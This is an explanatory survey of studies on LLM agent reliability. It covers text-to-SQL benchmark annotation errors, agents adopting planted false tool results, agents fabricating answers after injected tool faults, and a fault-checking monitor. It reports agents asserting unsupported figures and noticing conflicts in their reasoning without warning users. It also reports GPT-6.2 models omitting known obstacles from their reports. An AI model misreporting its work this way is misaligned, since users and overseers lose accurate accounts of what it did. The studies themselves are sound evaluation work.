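Most of the mistakes that a database catches are schema errors, such as choosing the wrong table or column. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) cites an analysis of 4,602 wrong queries from four systems, in which schema errors caused more than 80% of the failures to execute. But 36.1% of the errors on BIRD, a widely used benchmark, came from misreading the question or the schema, and a query with such an error can run normally. Models don't reliably find these errors afterwards. In a test with 2,018 examples labelled by experts, the best models judged only 75.16% correctly.

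Sometimes the result contains a hint that the query was wrong. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) found that many wrong queries ran successfully but returned only zeros, empty values or no rows, often because the model didn't know what the data looked like. For example, a filter for "Ana" finds nothing if the table stores "ANA". A wrong join is harder to notice, because it can return too many or too few rows while the number still looks plausible. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) calls these silent failures.

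### Execution accuracy and the scores in 2026

Most benchmarks judge a query by its result. Each question i comes with a database D_i and a reference query s_i* written by a person. The grading program runs both the model's query s_i and the reference query, and compares what they return. *OptiSQL* (2026) writes execution accuracy over N questions as

EX = (1/N) · Σ 1[run(s_i, D_i) = run(s_i*, D_i)]

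where the bracket counts as 1 if the two results are equal and 0 otherwise. The advantage is that two differently worded queries both count as correct if they return the same thing.

*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that two queries can return the same result without meaning the same thing. If Ana, Ben and Cleo had placed one order each, `COUNT(*)` would also have returned 3, and the grading program would have accepted it. In other cases the metric is harsh, because a query that misses one row out of a thousand scores zero, the same as one that returns nonsense. *SQLMorph* (2026) proposes instead measuring the share of returned cells that are correct and the share of correct cells that the query returned.

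BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, has 12,751 questions on 95 databases with the messy values found in real data. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* reports that data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, while GPT-4 scored 54.89% in 2023. In June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 took first place with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%.

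Spider 2.0 is closer to business use. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and a correct query can run to more than 100 lines. *Spider 2.0* reports that the researchers' own agent initially solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on BIRD. Scores then rose quickly, and on the 2026 leaderboard in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, the top system scored 90.31 on Snow, a version with 547 questions.

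Much of this progress comes from the harness. On the same leaderboard, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 25.78 with the benchmark's basic agent and 61.43 with an agent built by the Chinese company Meituan. Google Cloud notes that steps such as preparing the schema in advance can raise accuracy, which is why it entered a BIRD category restricted to single models. A company that connects a leading model to its own database probably won't match the leaderboard score.

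### Wrong reference answers

Execution accuracy is also reliable only if the reference query is right. Jin, Zhu and two colleagues checked this in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026). They had an AI agent test each reference query by running further queries on the database, then judged every flagged example themselves. They also searched for similar mistakes elsewhere in the same databases.

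Researchers found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD examples (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%). More than half of the faulty examples in each set reflected a misunderstanding of the data or the schema. One Spider query swapped longitude and latitude. A BIRD question was about grades 1 to 12, but its reference query used a column that includes kindergarten. Another BIRD query sorted times stored as text to find the slowest lap, which can put 11 minutes before 2 minutes.

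Some errors are less serious than others. In 78 of the faulty BIRD examples, the problem was partly an ambiguous question or an unclear output format, and a wrong query can still return the right result on a particular database. Spider's error rate may be lower now, because its maintainers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had taken their copy.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) suggests that the human check was worthwhile. Two database engineers reviewed 153 examples and judged 51 reference queries defective, but they agreed with an AI's flags only 71.2% of the time. The researchers chose the examples in groups, so the one-third of queries judged defective is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

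Jin and Zhu tested how much the errors affect rankings. They drew 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 published agents on both versions. For six questions they had to add rows to the database, because an incorrect query would otherwise have returned the correct result. Twelve agents scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh.

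With only 100 questions, the exact ranking of the agents is uncertain. But every agent answered the same questions before and after the corrections, so the changes in score come mostly from the corrections.

Some of these changes involved the same mistake as in the orders example. In five questions, the human annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of a count. CHESS included it, and the original benchmark marked its answers wrong. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, left it out on two of these questions, and the benchmark marked those answers right. BIRD scores may therefore count some wrong answers as correct because they repeat the annotators' mistakes, and count some right answers as wrong. Outsiders can't check how many errors BIRD's hidden test set contains.

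An ambiguous question remains ambiguous even with better reference queries. *BIRD-INTERACT*, a newer benchmark with 600 tasks, deliberately includes such questions. In one setting, the agent decides when to explore the database and when to ask a simulated user. In Harwick, an agent could ask the librarian whether renewals count as loans.

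## Whether the model believes what a tool returns

A tool can return false information without an error message. A web page may be out of date, and a program may count the wrong rows. The model then has to weigh the result against whatever it learned about the subject in training. Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they plant false content in tool results and check whether the final answer repeats it.

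### Adoption and override rates

Two rates describe what happens:

adoption rate = runs whose answer repeats the planted content / runs in which the planted content reached the model

override rate = the same fraction, counting only questions that the model answers correctly without tools

A high adoption rate doesn't prove that a model trusts its tools too much. If someone changed Harwick's population in the search result from 48,250 to 52,900, the agent would presumably report 52,900. This would be reasonable, because the model's weights contain nothing about the town and the search tool is there to fill such gaps.

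The override rate leaves out cases in which a false tool result replaces a model's correct answer. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but answer "Sydney" after seeing a search result that names Sydney.

It can be sensible for a model to accept a tool's result over what it learned in training if the facts may have changed since. A model that learned the name of Germany's chancellor in training should probably accept a different name if several recent pages give it. This reasoning doesn't apply to arithmetic or to events long past, because those facts don't change.

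### The overreliance study

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured both rates for 14 models with three tools:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions, writing their own queries. Another model rewrote the real search results so that they supported a false answer. For the German chancellor, the plausible version named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Other versions used an unrelated answer ("11") or an invented name ("Teslan Fengrave").
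- **A sub-agent,** meaning a second language model that does part of the job. It returned summaries of scientific papers and novels, in which the researchers had replaced one main claim. One false summary described the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as using convolution instead of attention.
- **A code executor.** Agents solved 300 problems with one arithmetic operation each, and the researchers altered every number that the program printed.

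For the code tool, they multiplied or divided each number by r = 1 + p/100, with p between 1 and 100 in the plausible version. In half the problems they also reversed the sign. With p = 20, Harwick's 6.48 loans per resident would become 7.78, 5.40, −7.78 or −5.40.

The table gives averages for the plausible versions. A question counts towards the override rate if the model got it right in at least two of three runs without the tool.

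| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Lowest and highest model | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 41.1% to 83.4% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 22.5% to 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 4.9% to 60.4% | 33.5% |

Cruder errors misled the agents less often. The agents adopted unrelated search answers 12.6% of the time and made-up answers 36.9% of the time. When the printed numbers were off by more than 100%, the agents adopted them 24.5% of the time.

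The average for code combines false numbers with the correct sign, which agents adopted 56.3% of the time, and false numbers with the sign reversed, which they adopted only 14.7% of the time. Adoption also varied by operation, from 13.0% for addition to 57.1% for logarithms, which are much harder to check without a computer. OpenAI's four models solved 85% to 94% of the problems on their own, yet they adopted the false number on those same problems 49% to 60% of the time.

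The search test is harder on the agents than ordinary browsing because the editing model removed the correct answer from every result, so agents saw no page that contradicted the planted answer. A careful person might also have believed it. But the override rate was 53.9% even for facts that never change. Without tools, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the false results.

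Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Their adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and their override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. These figures are rough because each model answered each question only once with the false results. The uncertainty range for Sonnet's override rate, for example, is 14% to 55%. All four models are older than the leading models in the office study.

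In longer tasks, the errors can add up. Six models had to look up a literary fact and use it in a calculation. They solved over 98% of these tasks when both tools worked, and 20% to 26% when both returned false results. The study's highest override rate, 91.9%, is less alarming than it looks because it comes from questions about long documents that the agent couldn't read, so it had only a sub-agent's report to go on. Without that report, the models got 40.3% of these four-choice questions right, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

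It isn't clear whether more capable models are more sceptical of tools. In this study, larger models and models that reason before answering generally adopted less false content. Qwen3-235B's adoption rate with the code tool, for example, fell from 37.9% to 19.2% with thinking on. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found the reverse effect of size when they gave agents a small neural network that sorts documents into categories. Agreement with the network's output rose from 60% to 98% as the language model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. But these are all small models, and agreeing with a tool is a mistake only when the tool is wrong.

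### The same false number from a tool and from a user

To test whether presentation matters, Yang and colleagues gave six of the models false content in three ways: as a tool result, as information from the user, and as text under the heading "Context:". The table shows how often the models adopted it.

| False content | As a tool result | From the user | Under "Context:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
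| Document summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Program output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The source made little difference for search results and summaries, but for program output, the override rate fell from 39.4% to 0.2% when the number came from the user.

The six models rejected nearly all of the user's false numbers but used the correct ones. Their accuracy was about 97% when the user's number was correct, compared with about 86% when they had no help.

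Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions also differed in tool access and in the structure of the interaction, so the results may not mean that models trust a computer more than a person. A model with a code tool could check a suspicious result by running another program, but the harness altered that output by the same factor. Printing a known number, such as 2, would have exposed the fault. The instructions may also matter. The prompt for the code tool includes "Use the tool to solve the problem", while the prompt for answering without tools includes "Solve the problem yourself". Yang and colleagues used the no-tool prompt when the user supplied search results, but they don't specify which prompt they used for program output.

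A simpler explanation fits all three rows. A model can work out a logarithm, at least roughly, but it can't work out who won an election last month. Without a code tool, it does the calculation and notices that the user's number is wrong, but when it has one, it leaves the calculation to the tool and has nothing to compare the output with. If this is right, the test shows that having a tool discourages models from doing their own calculations, and it is weak evidence about whom they trust. Either way, a model that resists false numbers in its prompt may still accept them from a tool.

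The 1.8% comes from a test in which the user stated a number once and didn't insist, so it doesn't show that models resist users in general. In *KC-Bench* (2026), a database returned a valid phone number and an old one marked "Not in Use". Some models correctly rejected the old number, but when a simulated user kept insisting on it, models such as GPT-5.1 gave in and used it in the next tool call.

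### Noticing a false result without saying so

Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely warned the user that something looked wrong when they repeated a false result. Only 4.2% of the search and code answers that contained planted content included such a warning. About two-thirds of the warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, when it used search. Excluding Muse Glimmer, the rate was 1.5%.

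Some of the models had noticed a problem. Nearly all of them called the code tool more times when its output was false. The two Qwen models with thinking on also show their full reasoning, and Yang and colleagues checked it in the runs where the model answered with the false number. With the code tool, Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 96.0% of these runs and wrote the correct value there in 64.2%, but it warned the user in only 12 of 173 answers. The smaller Qwen3-30B wrote the correct value in its reasoning in 73.0% of its runs and never warned the user.

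The 96.0% probably overstates how often the model doubted the number, because the label also covers remarks about rounding and formatting. The correct values are stronger evidence. GPT models mentioned a conflict in 4% to 15% of runs, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, so the real figure could be higher.

A model might write down the correct value and still answer with the false one because it treats its task as reporting the tool's output. The instruction to use the tool could encourage this, but it doesn't explain the missing warnings, since nothing in the prompt prevented the model from mentioning the discrepancy.

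Yang and colleagues also tested whether three open models' activations differ between runs in which the model accepts a true program output and runs in which it accepts a false one. They recorded each model's activations just after the first output and trained a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of run. Given one run of each kind, on problems it had not seen in training, the classifier ranked them correctly at least 99.3% of the time.

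The classifier may rely on visible differences between false and true outputs, such as a wrong sign or an implausible size, so its result doesn't show that the models had detected the false output. As with the classifier that predicted when a model needed a tool, the result also doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes its answer.

Other agents also notice conflicts and then fail to report them. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and harness, including Claude Code, on questions where sources disagreed with each other or with what the model had learned in training. The agents mentioned competing answers most often in the first tenth of a run. Some of the more accurate agents recognised a conflict during the run and then gave a wrong final answer without expressing any doubt.

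Expressions of doubt are also a poor guide to what an agent will do. Qwen2.5-7B could sound unsure about a misleading result and still follow it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that the model's runs were more likely to fail when it used more hedging words in its first step.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried three on six models. With "compare", they told the model to check a result against what it already knew. With "verify", they told it to run one different check if the result conflicted with its knowledge, and with "disclose", they told it to report the conflict to the user. Each cell of the table shows two changes in percentage points, first in the adoption rate when the tool returns false content and then in accuracy when the tool works.

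| Tool | "Compare" | "Verify" | "Disclose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | −7.8 / −3.3 | −5.4 / 0.0 | −3.4 / −0.9 |
| Sub-agent | −9.7 / −4.4 | −3.8 / +1.8 | −1.0 / −1.7 |
| Code executor | −9.0 / +0.2 | −9.8 / +0.1 | −1.6 / +0.1 |

"Verify" offers the best balance because it barely reduces accuracy. The gains in search are smaller than the table suggests, because the instructions also changed how often agents received the planted answer, so the rates cover different sets of questions. On the same questions, "compare" lowered adoption by 5.3 points and "verify" by 4.0. Effects also varied between models. Nearly all the accuracy lost with "compare" in search came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. With the code tool, "verify" cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29 points but had no effect on Gemma's or Muse's.

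A search provider could instead label its results. When every false result carried a "low" reliability label and the prompt included an instruction to consider the label, adoption fell by 4.0 points. Labels without that instruction had no clear effect. A provider would also have to identify the unreliable results before labeling them, and that is most of the difficulty.

Retraining did little to stop models from adopting false results. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on pairs of responses, one that resisted a false result and one that adopted it. This lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 83.1% to 78.4%, but also lowered its accuracy with correct results by 1.7 points. The changes in the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, whether the results were true or false, also made no clear difference. Fine-tuning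 on successful runs lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 11.0 points and raised its adoption rate by 12.1 points. These training runs used only a few hundred examples or questions, so a developer with far more data might do better.

They also tried adding a vector to the activations, as Gong and colleagues did with the decision to call a tool. The vector was the average difference between activations after false outputs and after true ones. Adding a small amount of it lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and left its accuracy with correct outputs at 100%. The largest amount cut adoption to 3% but also reduced accuracy with correct outputs to 10%. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting the vector raised accuracy on false outputs from 17% to 36%, whereas one would expect it to lower accuracy if the vector represented doubt.

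A developer can also make checking compulsory. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 maths problems and falsified one tool result in each. Haiku solved 72.4% and Sonnet 81.5%. When the harness made them reconsider before submitting an answer, both solved 100%. An optional checking tool helped much less, with scores of 79% to 85%, mainly because the models rarely used it. They had a fresh copy of the model review the result in only 7 of 54 runs.

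Compulsory checking caused few false alarms, with each model wrongly flagging one correct result out of 31. But the test was easy, because the models could do most of the problems without a tool and the fault disappeared if they repeated the call, which they did in 11 of the 55 runs with compulsory checking. In Yang and colleagues' test the fault persisted, so repeating the call would have returned the same false number.

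Rejecting a false result also helps only if the model has something better to fall back on. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that received correct search results, misleading ones or no information. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia pages, GPT-4o scored 65.8 with correct results, 52.7 with no information and 2.8 with misleading results, on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers added a filter that accepted a result only if repeated queries agreed. It caught nearly all the false results when they were frequent, but scores rose only modestly because the model then had to answer from memory. The same filter made Llama-3.1-8B perform worse.

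### How often tool and memory disagree

Planted errors show what a model does with a false result, but not how often its tools and its memory disagree in normal use. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models the same questions twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. If f(q) is the answer from memory and f(q; T) the answer with the tools T, there is a conflict whenever

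f(q) ≠ f(q; T)

The conflict rate ranged from 14.1% for GPT-4o to 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The paper reports an average of 49.8%, but the seven rates in its table average 39.9%. Conflicts were most common in mathematics and science.

Memory was sometimes a better source than the tool. For GPT-4o, only the tool answer was right on 7.2% of all questions, and only the answer from memory was right on 2.7%. For QwQ, an open reasoning model, the figures were 5.6% and 33.4%. A calculator rarely makes mistakes, so most of the wrong tool answers probably came from models using the tool badly or misreading its output.

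Cheng and colleagues then had each model resolve its own conflicts between memory and tool. GPT-4o chose the tool's answer 41.7% of the time when the tool was wrong and memory was right, and kept the answer from memory 41.9% of the time when the reverse was true, so it had no strong preference for either source. These numbers are approximate, partly because the paper's formula for the first rate uses one symbol for two different answers. Still, 41.7% is close to the override rates of the four stronger models in the overreliance study, even though these errors were not planted.

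Warning the models about misinformation lowered the conflict rate by 0.3 to 4.3 points. Giving them additional retrieved documents lowered it more, from 14.1% to 11.5% for GPT-4o and from 75.4% to 55.7% for QwQ. But a lower conflict rate isn't necessarily an improvement, since a tool and a model can agree on a wrong answer.

### Stubborn searchers that believe false results

Search agents can also seem to trust their tools too little. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* mostly searched for their own guesses and made little visible use of the supporting documents they found. In the overreliance study, by contrast, the models seemed to accept evidence far too easily, replacing more than half of their correct answers after seeing false search results.

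The two studies measure different stages of a run. An agent writes a query before seeing its result, so the query has to draw on what the agent already has, which is often a guess. The adoption rate describes the final answer, which the agent gives after seeing the results. An agent can search for its own guess and then drop it when it finds a different answer on a page.

The evidence also differs between the two studies. Yang and colleagues asked mostly short questions, and their edited results stated one false answer outright with nothing to contradict it. *LiveBrowseComp* used long puzzles, in which a useful document might settle only one of several clues and sit among many irrelevant documents. An agent that doesn't use such a document may not have recognised that it was relevant, which is different from distrusting it.

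*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents received a hypothesis before searching equal sets of sources for a right and a wrong answer. A wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 points. Telling agents to look for opposing evidence did not reliably help, even when they opened more of it. Some of the hypotheses came from the user, so part of the effect may be deference to the user rather than attachment to the hypothesis.

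These results suggest that whether a model keeps its initial answer depends on what the search returns. If every result gives the same answer, the model usually adopts it, even when it contradicts a correct memory. If the results are evenly split, the starting hypothesis has more influence. If nothing supports any answer, agents often abandon a correct guess, as they did in *LiveBrowseComp* when the researchers removed the supporting documents.

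Two other findings fit this account. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 when all its search results were correct, 39.1 when Zhang and colleagues falsified only the first, and 9.5 when every result was plausible but wrong. Sun and colleagues selected BrowseComp questions on which the model held a confident but wrong belief. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 55.2% of them correctly after searching, so it often replaced a wrong belief with what it found.

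This account is still a guess that combines evidence from different models, questions and harnesses. A direct test would give the same agents the same questions and vary only the share of results that support each answer and whether those results state the answer outright or only give a clue to it.

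## What agents do when a tool fails

In the overreliance study, researchers falsified the tool results. Tools also fail on their own, for example when a server times out, a file is locked, or a query returns only part of a table. The agent then has to find the answer another way or tell the user that it couldn't get one.

Suppose the Harwick agent asks for the 2025 loans and the database refuses the connection. The observation is an error message, so the failure is loud. If the connection instead drops halfway, and the agent receives only the 156,240 rows that had already arrived, the failure is silent because the observation has the same form as a complete result.

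An agent that doesn't reach the right answer can either fail honestly or fabricate a result. An honest failure is a reply such as "The loans database is unavailable, so I can't give a figure." Fabrication here means asserting a specific result that the correct data don't support, such as "The libraries made 3.24 loans per resident." Agents can also fabricate without calling any tool, which *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) relates to the design of the harness. An honest failure delays the librarian, but a fabricated figure could end up in the annual report.

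### The fault-injection study

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke agents' tools and recorded which kind of failure followed. The agents had eight tools, for reading, writing, listing and finding files, running shell commands, querying a database, making web requests and doing arithmetic. The databases and the files on disk were real, and the operating system enforced file permissions. A local web server returned prepared data so that every run received the same pages.

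The researchers used 30 tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative route to it. The minimum number of tool calls needed ranged from two to seven across tasks. In each task, the researchers made one chosen call fail the first time the agent tried it. Some faults persisted, while others were temporary, so that repeating the call worked half the time.

Four agents each did 525 runs with a fault, 2,100 in total. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the four, compared every final answer with the correct one.

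| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabrications as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 32% |

DeepSeek and Claude Haiku found the correct answer about equally often, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's.

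The labels are broader than they sound. "Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent asserted, including ordinary mistakes. "Honest failure" includes runs that ended with no answer, so Llama-3.1-8B's 55.2% may reflect limited ability more than honesty. The paper also gives no results for the 360 runs without a fault, which would show how many of the wrong answers were unrelated to the broken tool. All these rates apply to runs with a planned fault, so fabrications of this kind would be rarer in ordinary use, where most calls work.

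The grading seems reliable. Kaynar and colleagues first had language models sort runs by behaviour, such as getting stuck in a loop or drifting from the task, but two judges chose the same category only 67% of the time. With the three outcomes above, the judges agreed on 94% of runs.

### Why partial data are worse than no data

The outcome depended heavily on what went wrong. The next table pools the four agents.

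| Fault | If the agent repeats the call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
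| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one task, the agent had to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned only half the rows, and the agent replied "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750. The agent had added correctly, but nothing in the result showed that rows were missing. If the tool had denied access instead, the agent would have had no rows to add, and any total it gave would have been invented.

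The 38.3% for partial data is probably too low. The fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance because the original result had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the result made the difference by breaking the same call in the same way and changing only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a denial. Honest failures hardly changed, at 23% to 25%, but the share of correct answers rose from 42.0% with partial data to 60.5% with a denial. So a clear error message often led the agent to find another way to the answer, which is better than an honest failure.

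The real permission errors in the main experiment left much less room for this, probably because the operating system locked the file for every tool, while the simulated denial affected only one. When the researchers let agents change the file's permissions, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. (A user may not want an agent to unlock files by itself, of course.)

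Kaynar and colleagues' overall figures support their conclusion that the type of fault determines how agents fail more than the model does, but the fault explains only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8%, so most of the variation comes from something else. The conclusion also depends heavily on one fault, partial data. Across the other eight faults, fabrication ranged from 6.1% to 16.4%, a smaller spread than between the best and worst models. What the tool returned also mattered little for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated 37% of the time with partial data and 33% with a denial, while DeepSeek's rates were 25% and 0%.

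Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, also found a difference between loud and silent failures. The experiment ran six models through simulated jobs such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In each faulty run, one tool call returned either an error or a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. The 58.8% should be compared with a baseline of 26.8%, the rate at which agents reported problems when the call had worked.

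Agents detected all three kinds of error (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument) at rates within a percentage point of each other. Kraishan infers that agents respond to the error message and often fail to check the content. But the agents caught many wrong values, perhaps because some were impossible in context, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity.

Tests that check only what an agent changed can miss silent failures. For example, an agent that reads a wrong account balance may change nothing in the account but still tell the user the wrong balance. When a tool returned a wrong value, Kraishan's agents left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. Two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time, so the wrong value made no clear difference by this measure. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the match, to 39.9%.

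### Retries and reasoning

When faults persisted in the fault-injection study, agents that kept retrying the broken tool fabricated less often than those that rarely retried it, which doesn't fit the idea that fabrication is a last resort. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%. Those that repeated it once or not at all fabricated in 20.7%.

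Partial data don't look like a failure, so agents retry little when they get them, and these runs raise the fabrication rate of the group with few retries. When the tool denied access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried, so the higher rate in that group isn't evidence that retrying makes agents honest.

Tools returned partial or malformed data in 609 runs. In 554 of them, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion: the agent accepts the faulty data when they first arrive and bases its answer on them. Repeating the call would have returned the same faulty data in this test, so the agent would have needed a different check, such as querying the database for the number of rows.

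Written reasoning seems to help agents notice such problems. When the same agents acted without writing any reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. Correct answers stayed at about 45%, so nearly all the increase came from runs that would otherwise have been honest failures.

Kraishan's results appear to point the other way. In three pairs of related models, the one built for longer reasoning treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the other. It changed its next action 10.4 points more often but was no better at recovering. The models without extended reasoning could still write text between calls, so the comparison is between more and less reasoning. Kraishan also judged noticing from what the agent wrote next, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. The largest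 gap, 16.6 points, was between two Qwen3 models. In the overreliance study, Qwen3 models with thinking on often worked out the correct value in their reasoning but didn't warn the user, so part of the gap may come from faults the models noticed but didn't mention.

### A monitor that checks answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, a second language model that follows the run and can send the agent advice once an error has appeared. Their early version simply asked the model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. They replaced this with a series of checks, most of which are ordinary code:

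1. For a sum, average or count, the code recalculates the value from the rows that the agent retrieved, and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
2. For other values, the code looks for the main numbers in the answer, and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

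A rejection comes with advice, and the agent can revise its answer once. This makes mistaken rejections less costly.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the monitor ran without its fourth check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. Most of the gain in correct answers came from the two Llama models, whose rates rose by about 20 points each. The monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, so its advice during the run may have helped them as much as the checks did. Claude Haiku fabricated less with the monitor, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. The monitor also added 6.4 model calls to a run in which the agent averaged 11 steps.

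The monitor helped least with partial data, the fault that caused the most fabrication. The fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the fourth check it didn't fall at all. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted. In the revenue example, the wrong answer would pass because code that recalculates the total from the rows the agent retrieved also gets 32,000.

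The agent lacked the information it needed to check the result. The tool could return "rows 1 to 156,240 of 312,480" along with the data, which would show that half the rows were missing. A harness could also query the row count separately and compare. Telling the agent to check every result is easier, but Kraishan found no benefit from that instruction. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6% in the two Claude models that received it.

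### Unmentioned obstacles in the GPT-6.2 models

None of the four agents in the fault-injection study is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the two Llama models date from 2024. DeepSeek's low fabrication rate suggests that stronger models may fabricate much less, but Haiku's results show that a model can recover well from faults and still fabricate often.

There is some evidence that stronger models also leave things out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, both new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which substantially reduced the omissions. On most other alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary of OpenAI's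 safety overview in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz is not reassured, because he already considered GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned.

These results can't be compared directly with the fabrication rates. An agent can fail to mention a missing file without stating a false number, and OpenAI compared its models with a predecessor instead of measuring how they handle a table with half its rows missing. The overview also describes the obstacles as "known", so the models had noticed them and failed to report them, whereas an agent that adds up half the rows may not have noticed that any were missing.

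### Whether fabrication implies intent

The agent in the revenue example received rows, added them correctly and reported the sum. It made nothing up, and "fabricate" ordinarily means to make something up, usually on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the new models, uses an even stronger word than "fabricate" in its heading "Blocker Deception".

Did that agent have any reason to doubt the rows? By Bayes' rule, its reason for suspicion after an observation o depends on how much more likely o is when the data are incomplete:

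P(incomplete | o) / P(complete | o) = [P(o | incomplete) / P(o | complete)] · [P(incomplete) / P(complete)]

Suppose one query result in a hundred is missing rows, and an incomplete result looks as normal as a complete one. Seeing a normal-looking result then leaves the chance that rows are missing at 1%. An error message would raise that chance sharply, because it is far more likely to appear when rows are missing. An agent that received no sign of the missing rows therefore can't have intended to hide them.

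The agent was still careless, much like the office agents that misread a screen and reported the work as done. It wrote "across all rows" without checking that this was true, and one more query might have exposed the gap. The user gets a wrong total with no warning, just as if the agent had lied.

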